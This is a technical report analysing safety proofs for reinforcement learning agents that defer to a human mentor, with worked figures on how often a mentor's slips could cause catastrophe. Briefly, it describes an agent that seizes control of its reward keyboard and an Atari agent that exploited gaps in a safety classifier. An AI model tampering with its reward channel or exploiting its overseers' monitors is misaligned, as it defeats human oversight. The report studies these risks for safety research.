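# What safety guarantees for mentor-assisted agents require of the human mentor

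## Why a learning agent may need a mentor

A mentor-assisted agent is a learning program that can hand a decision to a trusted person, or to a program that people already trust, when its own experience does not settle what to do. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation, and it learns by changing what it does in light of past results. A few researchers have published mentor-assisted agents with proofs that, under certain assumptions, the agent avoids irreparable mistakes and still comes to perform well. These assumptions concern the environment, the agent's starting probabilities and the mentor. The assumptions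 about the mentor are hard to take for granted because the mentor will usually be human.

### Traps

An agent can safely learn by trial and error only if it can recover from its errors. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions in which it can't. In the starting state, action a gives a reward of 1 each time the agent takes it. Action b moves the agent permanently to a state where the reward is always 0. Suppose a second environment is identical except that a and b are swapped. Before its first move, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in. If it takes a with probability q, it gets stuck at zero reward with probability 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more, and the expected loss over T steps in that environment is at least roughly T/2 (own calculation,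 a label for arithmetic that comes from none of the papers). No algorithm does well in both environments, because the agent can only learn which one it is in by taking an action that may leave it stuck at zero reward.

The state that gives 0 reward forever is a trap, meaning that the agent can never recover the long-run reward it has lost. "Catastrophe" also has a broad meaning in this literature. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use it for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a robotic vehicle crash.

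The usual measure of a learner's success is regret, which is how much worse the agent does than a stated benchmark. Theorists want regret to be sublinear, meaning that the total grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average per step goes to zero. That is impossible in Kosoy's pair of environments. Most of learning theory avoids this problem, for example by assuming that the environment has no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and returning the agent to the start after each. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), whose "Heaven or Hell" problem closely resembles Kosoy's example, describes a less obvious method, which is to compare the agent with the benchmark only on the states that the agent itself has reached. An agent that has already gone to Hell then scores perfectly, since every action there is equally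 bad. These methods are harmless in a simulator but of little use for surgery, or for a spacecraft that nobody can train in simulation. Kosoy adds that algorithms with good episodic regret over sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Dropping these assumptions and requiring only asymptotic optimality, a weaker guarantee, still leaves the agent in danger. Asymptotic optimality requires that, in every computable environment, the agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best that any policy could achieve from the agent's current position. An agent in a trap meets this standard because no policy could do better from there. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent with this guarantee will, with probability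 1, end up either "destroyed" or "incapacitated".

The theorem is more general. For any event, either it happens or a time comes after which the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity to cause it with even some fixed small probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, a real-world agent that can no longer cause it has presumably lost much of its power to do anything, which is why Cohen and colleagues call it "incapacitated." They concede that the word would not suit a chess program.

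Their proof rests on a lemma that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it tries some course of action n times and then gives it up, though the opportunity keeps returning. There is a computable environment that matches the true one up to this point, but in which the next try brings maximal reward forever after. The agent's history fits both environments and the guarantee covers both, so the agent has to keep trying. If some available course of action has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − ε)^k, which goes to zero as k grows. The assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", is that no course of action there has a value approaching the maximum. Without it, the agent might already be doing so well that even maximal reward would offer no noticeable gain.

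The theorem does not apply to an agent whose designers do not require it to succeed in every computable environment. The standard case is a Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to a list of world-models, or hypotheses about how the environment responds to actions. It starts with a prior probability for each world-model and updates it on data by Bayes' rule to get a posterior probability. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 either gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step on, or gives 0 forever. The prior assigns probability ½ to "forever" and spreads the other ½ over the possible starting steps. At first, trying action 1 once is worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.5875 against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the posterior probability of "forever"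 rises to 102/103, another try is worth at most about 0.455, and the agent stops exploring permanently.

Such an agent may well survive longer, but its safety depends on the prior it happens to have. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) remark in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that the prior of the best-known agent of this type determines whether it avoids traps or steers into them. If the prior gives Kosoy's two environments equal probability, the agent can only guess at its first move.

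A Bayesian proof also requires realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among these hypotheses, so if the true environment is missing, the posterior may settle on a false one. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, assume realizability for both the environment and the mentor's policy. The assumption about the mentor is easy to overlook, but it fails if the agent considers only flawless mentors and the real one errs once in ten thousand decisions. Plaut and colleagues object that a prior broad enough to include the truth usually makes the posterior intractable to compute, and they rely instead on an assumption about similarity between situations.

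### Asking, and what counts as doing well

The agent in Kosoy's example lacks a piece of prior knowledge. Kosoy observes that for any task a person can accomplish, somebody already has such knowledge. That person can write it down as a formal specification or take part in the agent's learning. Much human knowledge is complex and partly intuitive, which favours taking part.

In a query, the agent asks the mentor to choose an action, which affects the environment exactly as if the agent had taken it. (Some authors call the mentor an "advisor" or "demonstrator" and the query "delegating" or "deferring".) The agent sees the mentor's action and its result, which give it evidence for later decisions. In the two-action example, one query to a mentor who knows the safe action is enough for the agent to learn which environment it is in. The agent sees the mentor play a and still receives the reward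 of 1. The theorems bound the harm or the regret. An agent that always queried would leave every decision to the mentor, so the theorems also show that the agent queries less and less often.

Regret, however, depends on the benchmark, which differs between the papers. Kosoy compares the agent with the best possible policy, Plaut and colleagues, in both of their papers, with the mentor, and Ebtekar and Cohen with the best of several mentors. If the two-action example had a third action, c, which gives a reward of ½ and changes nothing, and the mentor always played c, an agent that copied the mentor would have no regret against the mentor but a regret of ½ per step against the best policy (own calculation). The difference is more serious with a dangerous mentor. If the mentor, working alone, would eventually have played the fatal action, an agent that also plays it has done no worse than its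 benchmark, so the regret bound holds even though the agent is in the trap.

### Acting and vetoing

Another way to use a human is to let the agent choose its actions and have the human stop the dangerous ones. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human watch every frame while an agent learned Atari games. The human blocked catastrophic actions and replaced them with safe ones. After 4.5 hours, a classifier trained on the human's decisions took over. The agent caused no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, where the researchers had picked catastrophes that were simple to learn. In Road Runner, deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001. The remaining deaths occurred because the agent found situations where the classifier made mistakes.

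A mentor who acts needs to know only one safe thing to do, while an overseer who vetoes must recognize danger in someone else's proposal. Ebtekar and Cohen count this as an advantage of their scheme, and Cohen and Hutter explain that a mentor may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one so complex that the mentor would never have taken it. Saunders and colleagues kept their overseer's task easy by using only catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment, so the human had to notice an imminent disaster but needed no skill at the game. Losing a point at Pong is different because the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

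Cohen and colleagues use a mentor who acts, but they grant that vetoing would be the better method if the overseer could be trusted to recognize risky actions as they arise, since it disturbs a successful agent least. However, an overseer has to watch every step, whereas a mentor has to answer only when the agent asks. An overseer can fail whenever the agent proposes something dangerous, while a mentor can fail at any query, including one made in a situation where the agent would have chosen well on its own.

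### Three defective mentors

Real mentors are imperfect, and their imperfections affect a proof in different ways. This report will test every agent with the same three kinds of mentor.

A noisy mentor intends a sound action, but with probability r a random action replaces it, for example through a slip of the hand or a misread button. If c of the k available actions are catastrophic, noise alone produces a catastrophic action with probability rc/k. With r at 1% and one catastrophic action in a hundred, that is 1 in 10,000 (own calculation). Noise also changes the mentor's support, the set of actions the mentor has an above-zero probability of taking. Every action now has a probability of at least r/k, so the support includes all of them, and a guarantee that the agent never does what the mentor would never do no longer rules anything out.

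A suboptimal mentor avoids catastrophe but earns less reward than is possible. This is the least serious defect, and the literature on vetoing already separates it from the others. Saunders and colleagues accept that a car drives slowly while it learns, but not that it hits pedestrians. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats catastrophic actions as orders of magnitude worse than the rest. Cohen and colleagues avoid calling their mentor an expert because their results do not require the mentor to be near optimal.

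An occasionally catastrophic mentor has a small positive chance of taking an irreparable action when the agent asks. The slip rate p is the probability that a single queried action is catastrophic. Some slips come from noise, but a mentor may also misjudge a situation and deliberately choose an action without realizing it is catastrophic. These misjudgments occur in situations that mislead people, which could well be the unfamiliar ones in which the agent asks.

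### Exposure

The harm from an occasionally catastrophic mentor depends on the number of queries. Plaut and colleagues take the chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, given that none has happened yet, and multiply these chances to get the overall chance of avoiding it. Apply the same rule to queries alone. The agent comes through one query with probability 1 − p, and through n independent queries with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

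1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the mentor's slip rate p is 1 in 10,000 queries, the chance of at least one slip is about 1% after 100 queries, passes 50% at roughly 6,930, and reaches about 63% after 10,000. Keeping that chance to 1% over 10,000 queries would require a slip rate of about one in a million (own calculation, like the other figures in this part).

The total risk depends somewhat on whether the mentor's slips are independent. If one mentor in 10,000 always slips and the others never do, the average slip rate is still 1 in 10,000, but an agent that keeps to a single mentor faces a total risk of 1 in 10,000 however often it asks. The number of requests times the average slip rate, np, remains an upper limit on the risk of a slip even when slips are correlated. This limit covers only the mentor's errors, and the agent's own errors add to the risk.

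The problem can persist even though these agents ask less and less often, because the total number of queries can grow without limit while the query rate falls to zero. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, for example, starts an exploratory spell of mentor control with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, and the number of steps spent in such spells up to step T can grow in proportion to T^(2/3) log T, which has no upper limit. The table covers simpler agents, which ask for one action at a time, and keeps the slip rate at 1 in 10,000.

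| Probability of a query at step t | Rate at step 1,000,000 | Expected queries by then | Chance of catastrophe by then | Chance if the agent runs forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 1% | 10,000 | 63% | 100% |
| t^(−1/3) | 1% | about 15,000 | 78% | 100% |
| 1/t | 1 in a million | about 14 | 0.14% | 100% |
| 1/t² | 1 in a trillion | about 1.6 | 0.016% | 0.016% |

If an agent asks its mentor for help at a rate of t^(−1/3) at step t, the rate goes to zero, but by the millionth step the agent has asked more times in total than it would have at a flat 1%, because it asked so often early on. At a rate of 1/t, the total is also infinite in the limit, but it grows too slowly to matter in any agent's lifetime. The speed of the decline is therefore what matters, and a proof that the rate tends to zero may not establish it. Cohen and Hutter prove that the rate tends to zero with probability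 1, but they don't show how fast.

The safety arguments mostly assume that p is exactly zero, which makes the exposure zero for any number of queries. Kosoy requires a mentor who never takes an action that enters a trap. Ebtekar and Cohen state that their safety guarantees depend on the mentors never causing the bad event, and they say that whether this is feasible still needs study.

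## The Cohen–Hutter pessimistic agent

The agent that Cohen and Hutter designed in 2020 is a Bayesian learner that judges each plan by how badly it could turn out, according to the world-models the agent still finds plausible. It defers to its mentor when the mentor might do noticeably better, or when every plan could turn out as badly as possible. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor and that the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. They also proved a safety guarantee: a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, except through an action that the mentor chooses.

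### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent starts with a countable, possibly infinite list of world-models, each with a prior probability above zero. The true environment must be on the list.

The designer sets a number β between 0 and 1. The agent ranks the world-models by posterior probability and keeps them from the top down until their combined probability exceeds β. It then calculates each policy's value (the expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1) under every world-model it kept. The lowest of these values is the policy's pessimistic value, and the agent picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

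Suppose world-models A, B and C have posterior probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%. A familiar plan has a value of 0.6 in all three. A new plan has a value of 0.9 in A and C but 0.1 in B. An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over the models, gets about 0.85 for the new plan and chooses it. With β at 0.85, the pessimistic agent chooses it too, because A alone exceeds 85%. With β at 0.95, the agent has to include B, so the new plan's pessimistic value drops to 0.1 and the agent stays with the familiar plan (own calculation).

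With probability 1, the predictions of all the world-models in the top set converge to the true consequences of what the agent does, so its pessimism about familiar actions wears off. Their predictions can still differ for actions that nobody has tried, and the worst case for those actions stays bad.

In the forum post that introduced Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen gives an informal example in which operators reward an agent by typing at a keyboard. In one world-model the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and in another on which keys somebody presses. An agent that gave the keyboard model enough weight would try to take control of the keyboard. A pessimistic agent with both models in its top set would give that plan a low value, since it would leave the operators dissatisfied. The mentor's demonstrations make all the top models roughly accurate about normal actions, so the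 agent still has acceptable plans to choose from. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as motivation and do not claim that it settles the matter.

Nobody can run the agent on a realistic problem, because even the approximate version goes through every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to its planning horizon. That horizon is 459 steps with a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerated error of 0.01 (own calculation).

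### When the agent asks

Pessimism discourages the agent from exploring, so the mentor has to do the exploring. The agent also keeps a list of mentor-models, which are policies the mentor might be following. It updates their probabilities only on steps where the mentor acted.

At each step, the agent samples one mentor-model and one world-model according to their posterior probabilities, and computes the value X of following that mentor-model in that world. It queries the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z, where Y is the agent's own best pessimistic value and Z is a positive random number, for example drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. With that distribution, if X exceeds Y by 0.2, the chance of a query is 10% (own calculation). Queries therefore continue until the gap closes.

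The agent also queries whenever Y is 0, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition. In Kosoy's example, one of two actions is a trap. Suppose the agent thinks each action is equally likely to be the safe one. If β is at least ½, both world-models are in the top set. Each action has a value of 0 under one of the two models, so Y is 0 and the agent queries (own calculation).

This depends on the definition limiting the agent to deterministic policies. Flipping a coin between the two actions would have a value of ½ in both worlds, so an agent that could choose to randomize might flip the coin instead of asking.

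Cohen and Hutter assume that the rewards the agent receives never fall below some positive number. The agent considers zero reward possible but never sees it, so with probability 1 the zero condition arises only finitely often. According to Cohen's post, if somebody gave a reward of zero, only the performance results would fail, and the safety result would still hold.

### Matching the mentor

By Corollary 6, the performance result, any shortfall in the pessimistic policy's value relative to the mentor's converges to zero over time with probability 1.

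The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a mentor-model and a world-model both stay plausible, and that following that mentor in that world would repeatedly beat the agent by some fixed margin. The agent would keep drawing this pair and querying, sometimes for many steps in a row, and so would learn what following the mentor for that many steps leads to. If the advantage came within those steps, the pessimistic value would reflect it, and the agent's own policy would already do as well. The advantage must therefore come after more than one step, then more than two, and so on for any number of steps. Discounting eventually makes such a distant advantage smaller than the margin, which contradicts the assumption. The true mentor and the true environment are one of the pairs that stay plausible, so the agent's value must catch up with the mentor's.

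Both values start from the actual history, so Corollary 6 can hold for an agent that is already in a trap, as can a regret bound against the mentor.

Corollary 7 states that the probability of a query goes to zero, again with probability 1. A query becomes likely only if some plausible mentor would do much better than the agent, and by the argument above such gaps in performance close.

### The precedent theorem

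Cohen and Hutter define an event as a set of histories that each end in an action. An event E happens when the latest action completes one of these histories. Cohen's example is "Everyone is probably about to be dead." The designers need only an upper limit on the computing time and memory needed to check whether E has just happened; they don't need to know how to define E.

Theorem 11 covers the agent's whole lifetime. With at least the probability below, whenever E has not yet happened, it does not happen at the next step either, unless the mentor selects the action:

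1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ))

Here μ is the true environment, w(μ) is its prior probability, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on E. The proof depends on another world-model, μ_E, which matches μ exactly until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. A program for μ_E only has to run μ and check for E at each step. Cohen and Hutter's list includes every environment within a certain computing budget, so it also includes μ_E. The constant c_E is the prior probability of μ_E divided by that of μ.

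Until E happens, μ and μ_E make identical predictions, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c_E whatever data the agent observes.

The world-models outside the top set have a combined probability of less than 1 − β, so μ_E must be in the top set if its probability is above 1 − β. Any policy whose next action would cause E then has a pessimistic value of 0, because under μ_E it gets no reward from that moment on. If another policy has a pessimistic value above 0, the agent prefers it. Otherwise, the zero condition applies and the mentor decides. The agent does not cause E by its own choice in either case.

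The protection can fail if misleading data lower the true environment's probability so far that μ_E, whose probability falls in proportion, drops out of the top set. By Doob's martingale inequality, the chance that the true environment's probability ever falls to 1/c of its prior is at most 1/c. Setting c to c_E w(μ)/(1 − β) gives the theorem. Since c_E w(μ) is the prior probability of μ_E, the chance of failure is at most the share of probability that the agent may ignore, 1 − β, divided by the prior probability of μ_E.

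### How pessimistic the agent has to be

Suppose c_E is 2^−20, or about one in a million, and w(μ) is 0.5. For a failure probability of at most 1%, 1 − β must be about 4.8 × 10^−9 (own calculation, like the other figures under this heading), so the agent may ignore only world-models that together have about five billionths of the total probability.

These inputs are favorable. If each extra bit in a world-model's program halves its prior probability, a c_E of 2^−20 means that 20 bits are enough to describe E. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, 1 − β would have to be about 4 × 10^−33. A prior of 0.5 is also high for an agent that has seen nothing yet. Ebtekar and Cohen, whose own bound avoids the factor w(μ), call the 2020 bound looser because it depends on the complexity of the environment.

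The argument that such an agent would be useful assumes a much lower β. Cohen and Hutter ask how often people overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have observed. They hesitantly answer "very often", and an agent with β at 0.99 could exploit these patterns. But with β at 0.99 and the same c_E and w(μ), the theorem's upper bound on the failure probability is about 21,000, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Far fewer overlooked patterns are certain to within five parts in a billion. Cohen concedes in his post that it is unclear how useful the agent would be once it was pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety. He expects smaller values of β to be enough for the keyboard case, but he has no proof.

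### What the results assume about the mentor

Cohen and Hutter's only assumption about the mentor is that its policy belongs to the countable list of mentor-models. The proofs of Corollaries 6 and 7 depend on this assumption, but the proof of Theorem 11, the precedent theorem, does not use the mentor-models, and Doob's inequality applies whoever chooses the actions. The precedent theorem therefore holds for any mentor policy, including a malicious one (this report's inference from the proof).

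The setup also assumes that the mentor follows a policy, meaning a rule that takes the recorded history and returns action probabilities. A surgeon who reacts to something the agent's sensors miss does not follow such a rule. The same incision might then go well when the surgeon chooses it and badly when the agent does, and a world-model that takes only the history and the action as input cannot represent the difference.

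The theorem guarantees safety only with the added assumption that the mentor never causes E. Cohen and Hutter state this assumption in words after the theorem, supposing that "we trust the mentor not to cause this catastrophe." Cohen points out in his post that if E occurs, the mentor will almost certainly have caused it. His doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), includes the condition in the result itself, which covers any given novel event "that a mentor would never cause". The thesis also applies pessimism to an agent that only imitates.

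### Suboptimal and noisy mentors

A suboptimal mentor lowers the agent's reward but not its safety. Suppose the mentor in the three-action version of Kosoy's example always plays c, for a reward of ½. The agent's best worst-case reward is then ½, from playing c. It may query a few times because some mentor-models would do better, but each time it sees the mentor play c. Eventually it plays c forever, so it never enters the trap and never learns which of the other two actions would have given a reward of 1 (own calculation). Corollary 6 holds exactly, since the agent does as well as its mentor.

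Cohen and Hutter title Corollary 12 "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". It applies Theorem 11 to the event E that somebody takes an action to which the mentor's policy gives a probability of exactly zero. The mentor can't cause E, so the theorem implies that the probability that the agent never takes such an action approaches 1 as β approaches 1. A noisy mentor gives every action a positive probability, so the corollary is still true for such a mentor but doesn't rule out any actions.

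Corollary 12 also requires a program that can check, within the agent's computing budget, whether the mentor would ever take a given action. For a human mentor, the program would have to determine what a particular person would never do. Such a program is unlikely to be short, which would make μ_E improbable and push the necessary β even closer to 1.

A natural repair is to replace "never" with "hardly ever". Take the noisy mentor of the previous section, who has 100 actions to choose from and acts at random 1% of the time, so each unintended action has a 1 in 10,000 probability. Let E be the event that somebody takes an action that the mentor would take with probability below 2 in 10,000. Any of the 99 unintended actions would then cause E. But the mentor also causes E in about 1% of queries, and is more likely than not to have done so after 70 (own calculation). Broadening the event restricts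 the agent more, but also makes the mentor more likely to cause it first.

For one specific catastrophe, Theorem 11 works better with a noisy mentor. If one of the 100 actions is catastrophic, the mentor takes it by accident once in 10,000 queries on average. Until that happens, the agent is as unlikely as before to take it on its own.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) return to the title of Corollary 12 in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They apply the phrase to the common practice of restraining language models by penalizing departures from a trusted policy. They show that this penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the "trusted" policy is really a Bayesian prediction of what somebody trustworthy would do. They propose an alternative principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

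### When the mentor causes the catastrophe

Theorem 11 still holds if an occasionally catastrophic mentor causes E during a query, because its exception covers this case. The probability that E ever happens is at most the agent's share, (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)), plus the mentor's share, which is the mentor's slip rate times the expected number of queries. If the agent's share is 1% and the slip rate is 1 in 10,000, the mentor's share is larger once the expected number of queries exceeds 100 (own calculation). Making the agent more pessimistic reduces only the agent's share.

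After the slip, the theorem for E also no longer rules out the agent causing E itself. In μ_E, the reward is 0 from the moment E happens, but the true reward at the next step is above zero, so the agent's probability for μ_E drops to zero at once.

This makes no difference if E ends everything, but many irreparable harms leave the agent running. Suppose E is a fatal overdose in a hospital. If the reward hardly changes after the mentor gives one, the agent learns that an overdose does not reduce its reward. If the operators cut the reward sharply, ordinary learning will discourage a repeat. But that protection depends on the operators penalizing the right thing, and Cohen and Hutter wanted protection against events nobody had thought to specify.

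The operators could also respond by giving a reward of exactly zero from then on. This breaks Cohen and Hutter's assumption about rewards, but μ_E would then not be ruled out. As long as μ_E stayed in the top set, every policy would have a pessimistic value of 0, and the agent would hand every later decision to the mentor (own inference).

Some protection can remain after E has happened once, because "E happens for the second time" is itself an event. The world-model for this event matches the truth through the first occurrence of E and gives reward 0 forever after the second, so the first occurrence does not refute it. Its program needs only a counter in addition to the check for E. Cohen and Hutter remark that the theorem extends to any list of world-models that contains the required modified versions. A list defined by a computing budget contains this one as long as the counter fits within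 the budget.

The second occurrence therefore counts as a new event, but the agent needs a higher β to give the same guarantee. If the counter lengthens the program by three bits, the prior probability of the new world-model is one eighth that of μ_E. To keep the failure probability at 1%, 1 − β has to fall from 4.8 × 10^−9 to about 6 × 10^−10. If β stays the same, the upper bound on the failure probability rises from 1% to 8% (own calculation). The designer must set β in advance, high enough to cover as many slips as the mentor might make. The section on the Golden Handcuffs agent gives the exact requirement for that design.

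### How often the mentor gets the chance

Rohin Shah, who summarized the work for the Alignment Newsletter in a comment under Cohen's post, wrote that the agent "queries the mentor finitely many times". Cohen and Hutter prove only that the zero condition triggers finitely many queries and that the probability of other queries goes to zero. The agent could still make infinitely many of those other queries, so Shah's claim may be true, but it doesn't follow from Corollary 7.

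Cohen and Hutter say they would have liked finite bounds, but the only ones they knew of for agents in general environments were bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own policy. Ebtekar and Cohen explain that one difficulty is that, under a prior that covers all computable environments, an agent's confidence that its rewards will never turn negative can grow more slowly than any computable function.

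Shah also took Cohen's worry about usefulness to mean that an agent with a safe β might end up always deferring. Corollary 7 rules this out in the limit, but the agent could still always defer during a long initial period. One can estimate how long that period might last because the arrival of step t is also an event. For every t there is a world-model in which the reward drops to 0 forever at step t, whatever anyone does. If that world-model is in the top set when step t arrives, the agent has to query.

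Suppose that, for each t, this world-model starts with 1/(2t(t + 1)) times the true environment's probability, a share that declines slowly and adds up to ½ over all t. With the β from the worked example, the agent has to query at each of the first 7,240 steps if the true environment's probability never falls below its initial 0.5. Even if that probability fell to 0.005, the lowest level at which the protection for E still works, the agent would have to query at 723 steps. With a slip rate of 1 in 10,000, the mentor's chance of causing a catastrophe is about 52% over 7,240 queries and 7% over 723 (own calculation).

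Other priors would give other numbers, but more pessimism never reduces the chance of a query in a given situation. Raising β adds world-models to the top set, which can lower the agent's pessimistic value but never raise it. A designer who raises β to make the agent safer may therefore also make it rely more on the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with N steps in which the mentor takes every action. The agent would then use its posterior as its new prior, which could make w(μ) much larger. If w(μ) were originally one in a million, the 1% target would require 1 − β to be about 9.5 × 10^−15. Raising w(μ) to 0.5 would loosen that requirement by a factor of half a million. However, the mentor's steps do not change c_E, because μ and μ_E fit them equally well, so they can't compensate for an event that is complicated to describe (own calculation).

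The mentor can slip at any step of the opening run, just as during a query, so the exposure formula applies to all N steps. If the mentor would have done this work anyway, as a surgeon would have operated on the same patients, the run adds no risk to the world. But a slip during the run still eliminates μ_E before the agent makes its first decision.

### Pessimism is not imitation

An extremely pessimistic agent does not always behave just like its mentor. Cohen and Hutter found a simple counterexample with two actions, heads and tails, which give rewards of 1 and ½ respectively. The mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin, so the mentor's value is ¾.

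By Corollary 6, the agent's value must eventually stay close to ¾ or above it at every step. Because discounting gives sooner rewards more weight, an agent that alternated between heads and tails would have a value below ¾ each time it was about to play tails (about 0.737 with a discount factor of 0.9, own calculation). To make up for a tails, the agent has to play more heads than tails soon afterwards. By Theorem 15, the long-run share of heads stays above one half with probability 1, whatever the value of β.

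The agent has learned that heads gives more reward. Cohen and Hutter suggest one might be glad of this, but they also use the example to show that the agent lacks a certain kind of safety guarantee. Suppose an observer is trying to decide whether the coin is fair or slightly biased towards heads, and let E be the event that the observer becomes 99% certain of the bias. E would have only a small probability of ever happening if the mentor made every choice, but it happens with probability 1 with the pessimistic agent.

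Combined with Theorem 11, this implies that if β is high enough, the mentor will almost certainly cause E, while flipping the same fair coin as always (own derivation). A computer can easily check for E by counting heads, so the agent will almost certainly not be the one to cause it, but E is certain to happen. Presumably the agent plays extra heads until one more would trigger E, and then holds back. It loses reward by holding back, so it keeps querying, and eventually the mentor flips the head that triggers E.

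The mentor's slip is a side effect of the agent's search for reward, not something the agent is trying to cause. By Corollary 14, at such a β an unprecedented E is probably useless to the agent, because the agent's pessimistic value after E would be 0.

A mentor's slip rate therefore depends on the situations that the agent creates. A person who draws water from a tank about as often as they refill it might almost never run it dry. But if an agent has been drawing slightly more and has left one litre, the same person can empty the tank with an ordinary withdrawal. Ebtekar and Cohen allude to this difficulty when they note that each mentor "inherits the past actions of other policies". The safety argument needs a mentor who never causes E even in those situations, and a record of safe decisions from before the agent arrived would not show whether the mentor meets that requirement.

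## The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen published the Golden Handcuffs agent in April 2026. Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, it leaves unprecedented events to a mentor. It does this by averaging over world-models that include one enormous penalty, whereas the older agent plans for the worst plausible case. This change let them prove a finite limit on the expected number of queries made for safety, and a safety result with no failure probability. Their result also shows how much extra caution the agent needs to stay safe after a mentor has made a mistake.

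### A penalty that never comes

The true environment gives rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses. The prior covers every environment a program can simulate, including random ones, and each extra bit in the program halves an environment's prior probability. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, uses the same kind of prior.

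The agent values a plan by its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between −L and 1. Suppose L is 999 and a familiar plan has a value of 0.6. A new plan would earn 1 at every step unless it set off the penalty, which would then last forever. If the agent gives the penalty a probability of q, the new plan has a value of 1 − 1,000q, so the agent prefers the familiar plan once q is above 0.04% (own calculation). A long run of good rewards makes the penalty very unlikely for familiar actions but gives little evidence about actions that nobody has tried. The agent therefore has a lot to lose from novelty, like an employee whose benefits are too generous to give up, which is the usual meaning of "golden handcuffs".

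### Two ways a mentor takes over

Before each step, the agent computes the value of the best policy it can find. If that value is −1 or lower, the agent hands the decision to a mentor, a condition Ebtekar and Cohen call the safety trigger. True rewards are never negative, so only the imagined penalty can push the value that low. If L is 999 and the best plan would otherwise earn 1 at every step, a 0.2% chance of a lasting penalty is enough to meet the condition (own calculation).

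The agent also hands control to its mentors at random times so it can learn from them. At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), it picks one mentor and follows that mentor for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, a spell lasts about 23 steps around the millionth step and 35 around the billionth (own calculation). One step would not be enough, because a mentor's plan may produce rewards only later. Discounting makes whatever comes after the spell unimportant.

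At all other times the agent follows its own reward-seeking policy, which Ebtekar and Cohen call the optimizing policy.

### Regret against the best mentor

The capability theorem compares the agent's value at each step with that of the best mentor, starting from the history that the agent has actually reached. Take the agent's shortfall at each step, square it, and add up the squares over T steps. The expected total is at most

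T^(2/3) ln T / (4(1 − γ)) + 12(L + 1)² T^(1/3) / (1 − γ)² + 8L(L + 1)² ln(1/w(μ)) / (1 − γ)³ + 4(L + 2)² T^(2/3) ln(1/w(μ)) / ε² + 6(L + 1)² T^(2/3).

As before, w(μ) is the prior probability of the true environment. The benchmark includes every mentor the agent picks with probability at least ε when a spell begins.

The first term counts the steps that exploring mentors take. The second and third allow for plans that a spell or the safety trigger interrupts. The fourth covers the agent's errors in predicting what its mentors would achieve, and the last covers what a mentor would have earned after the end of a spell. No term grows faster than T^(2/3) ln T, so the average squared shortfall goes to zero. The sum of the unsquared shortfalls is therefore also sublinear, growing at most like T^(5/6) times the square root of ln T (own calculation).

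The theorem requires that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and never gives a negative reward, but it requires very little of the mentors. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, the Golden Handcuffs agent keeps no list of mentor-models, so a noisy or careless mentor violates no assumption of the regret proof. A bad mentor only lowers the benchmark against which the agent's regret is measured. However, as with Cohen and Hutter's performance result, the bound can hold for an agent that is already in a trap.

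### A limit on safety queries

By Theorem 3, the expected number of steps at which the safety trigger holds is at most

L ln(1/w(μ)) / (1 − γ),

however long the agent runs. The proof treats each trigger as a failed prediction. For the predicted value to fall to −1, the agent must expect negative rewards with a discounted probability of at least 1/L. Those rewards never come. A Bayesian agent can make only so many mistakes of this kind, because each one shifts probability towards the truth. For the next reward alone, the probabilities that it assigns to a negative outcome add up to at most ln(1/w(μ)) over its whole lifetime. For a reward s steps ahead, the limit is s times larger, and discounting the future rewards produces the factor 1/(1 − γ).

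Cohen and Hutter had no finite bound of this kind. Ebtekar and Cohen get one because the trigger depends mainly on near-future rewards. The agent may be extremely slow to rule out ever receiving negative rewards, but it usually becomes confident about near-future rewards much sooner.

The limit is proportional to L. If γ is 0.9 and the true environment has a prior probability of 2^−100, the limit is about 690,000 queries when L is 1,000 and about 690 million when L is a million (own calculation).

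### Stopping complexity

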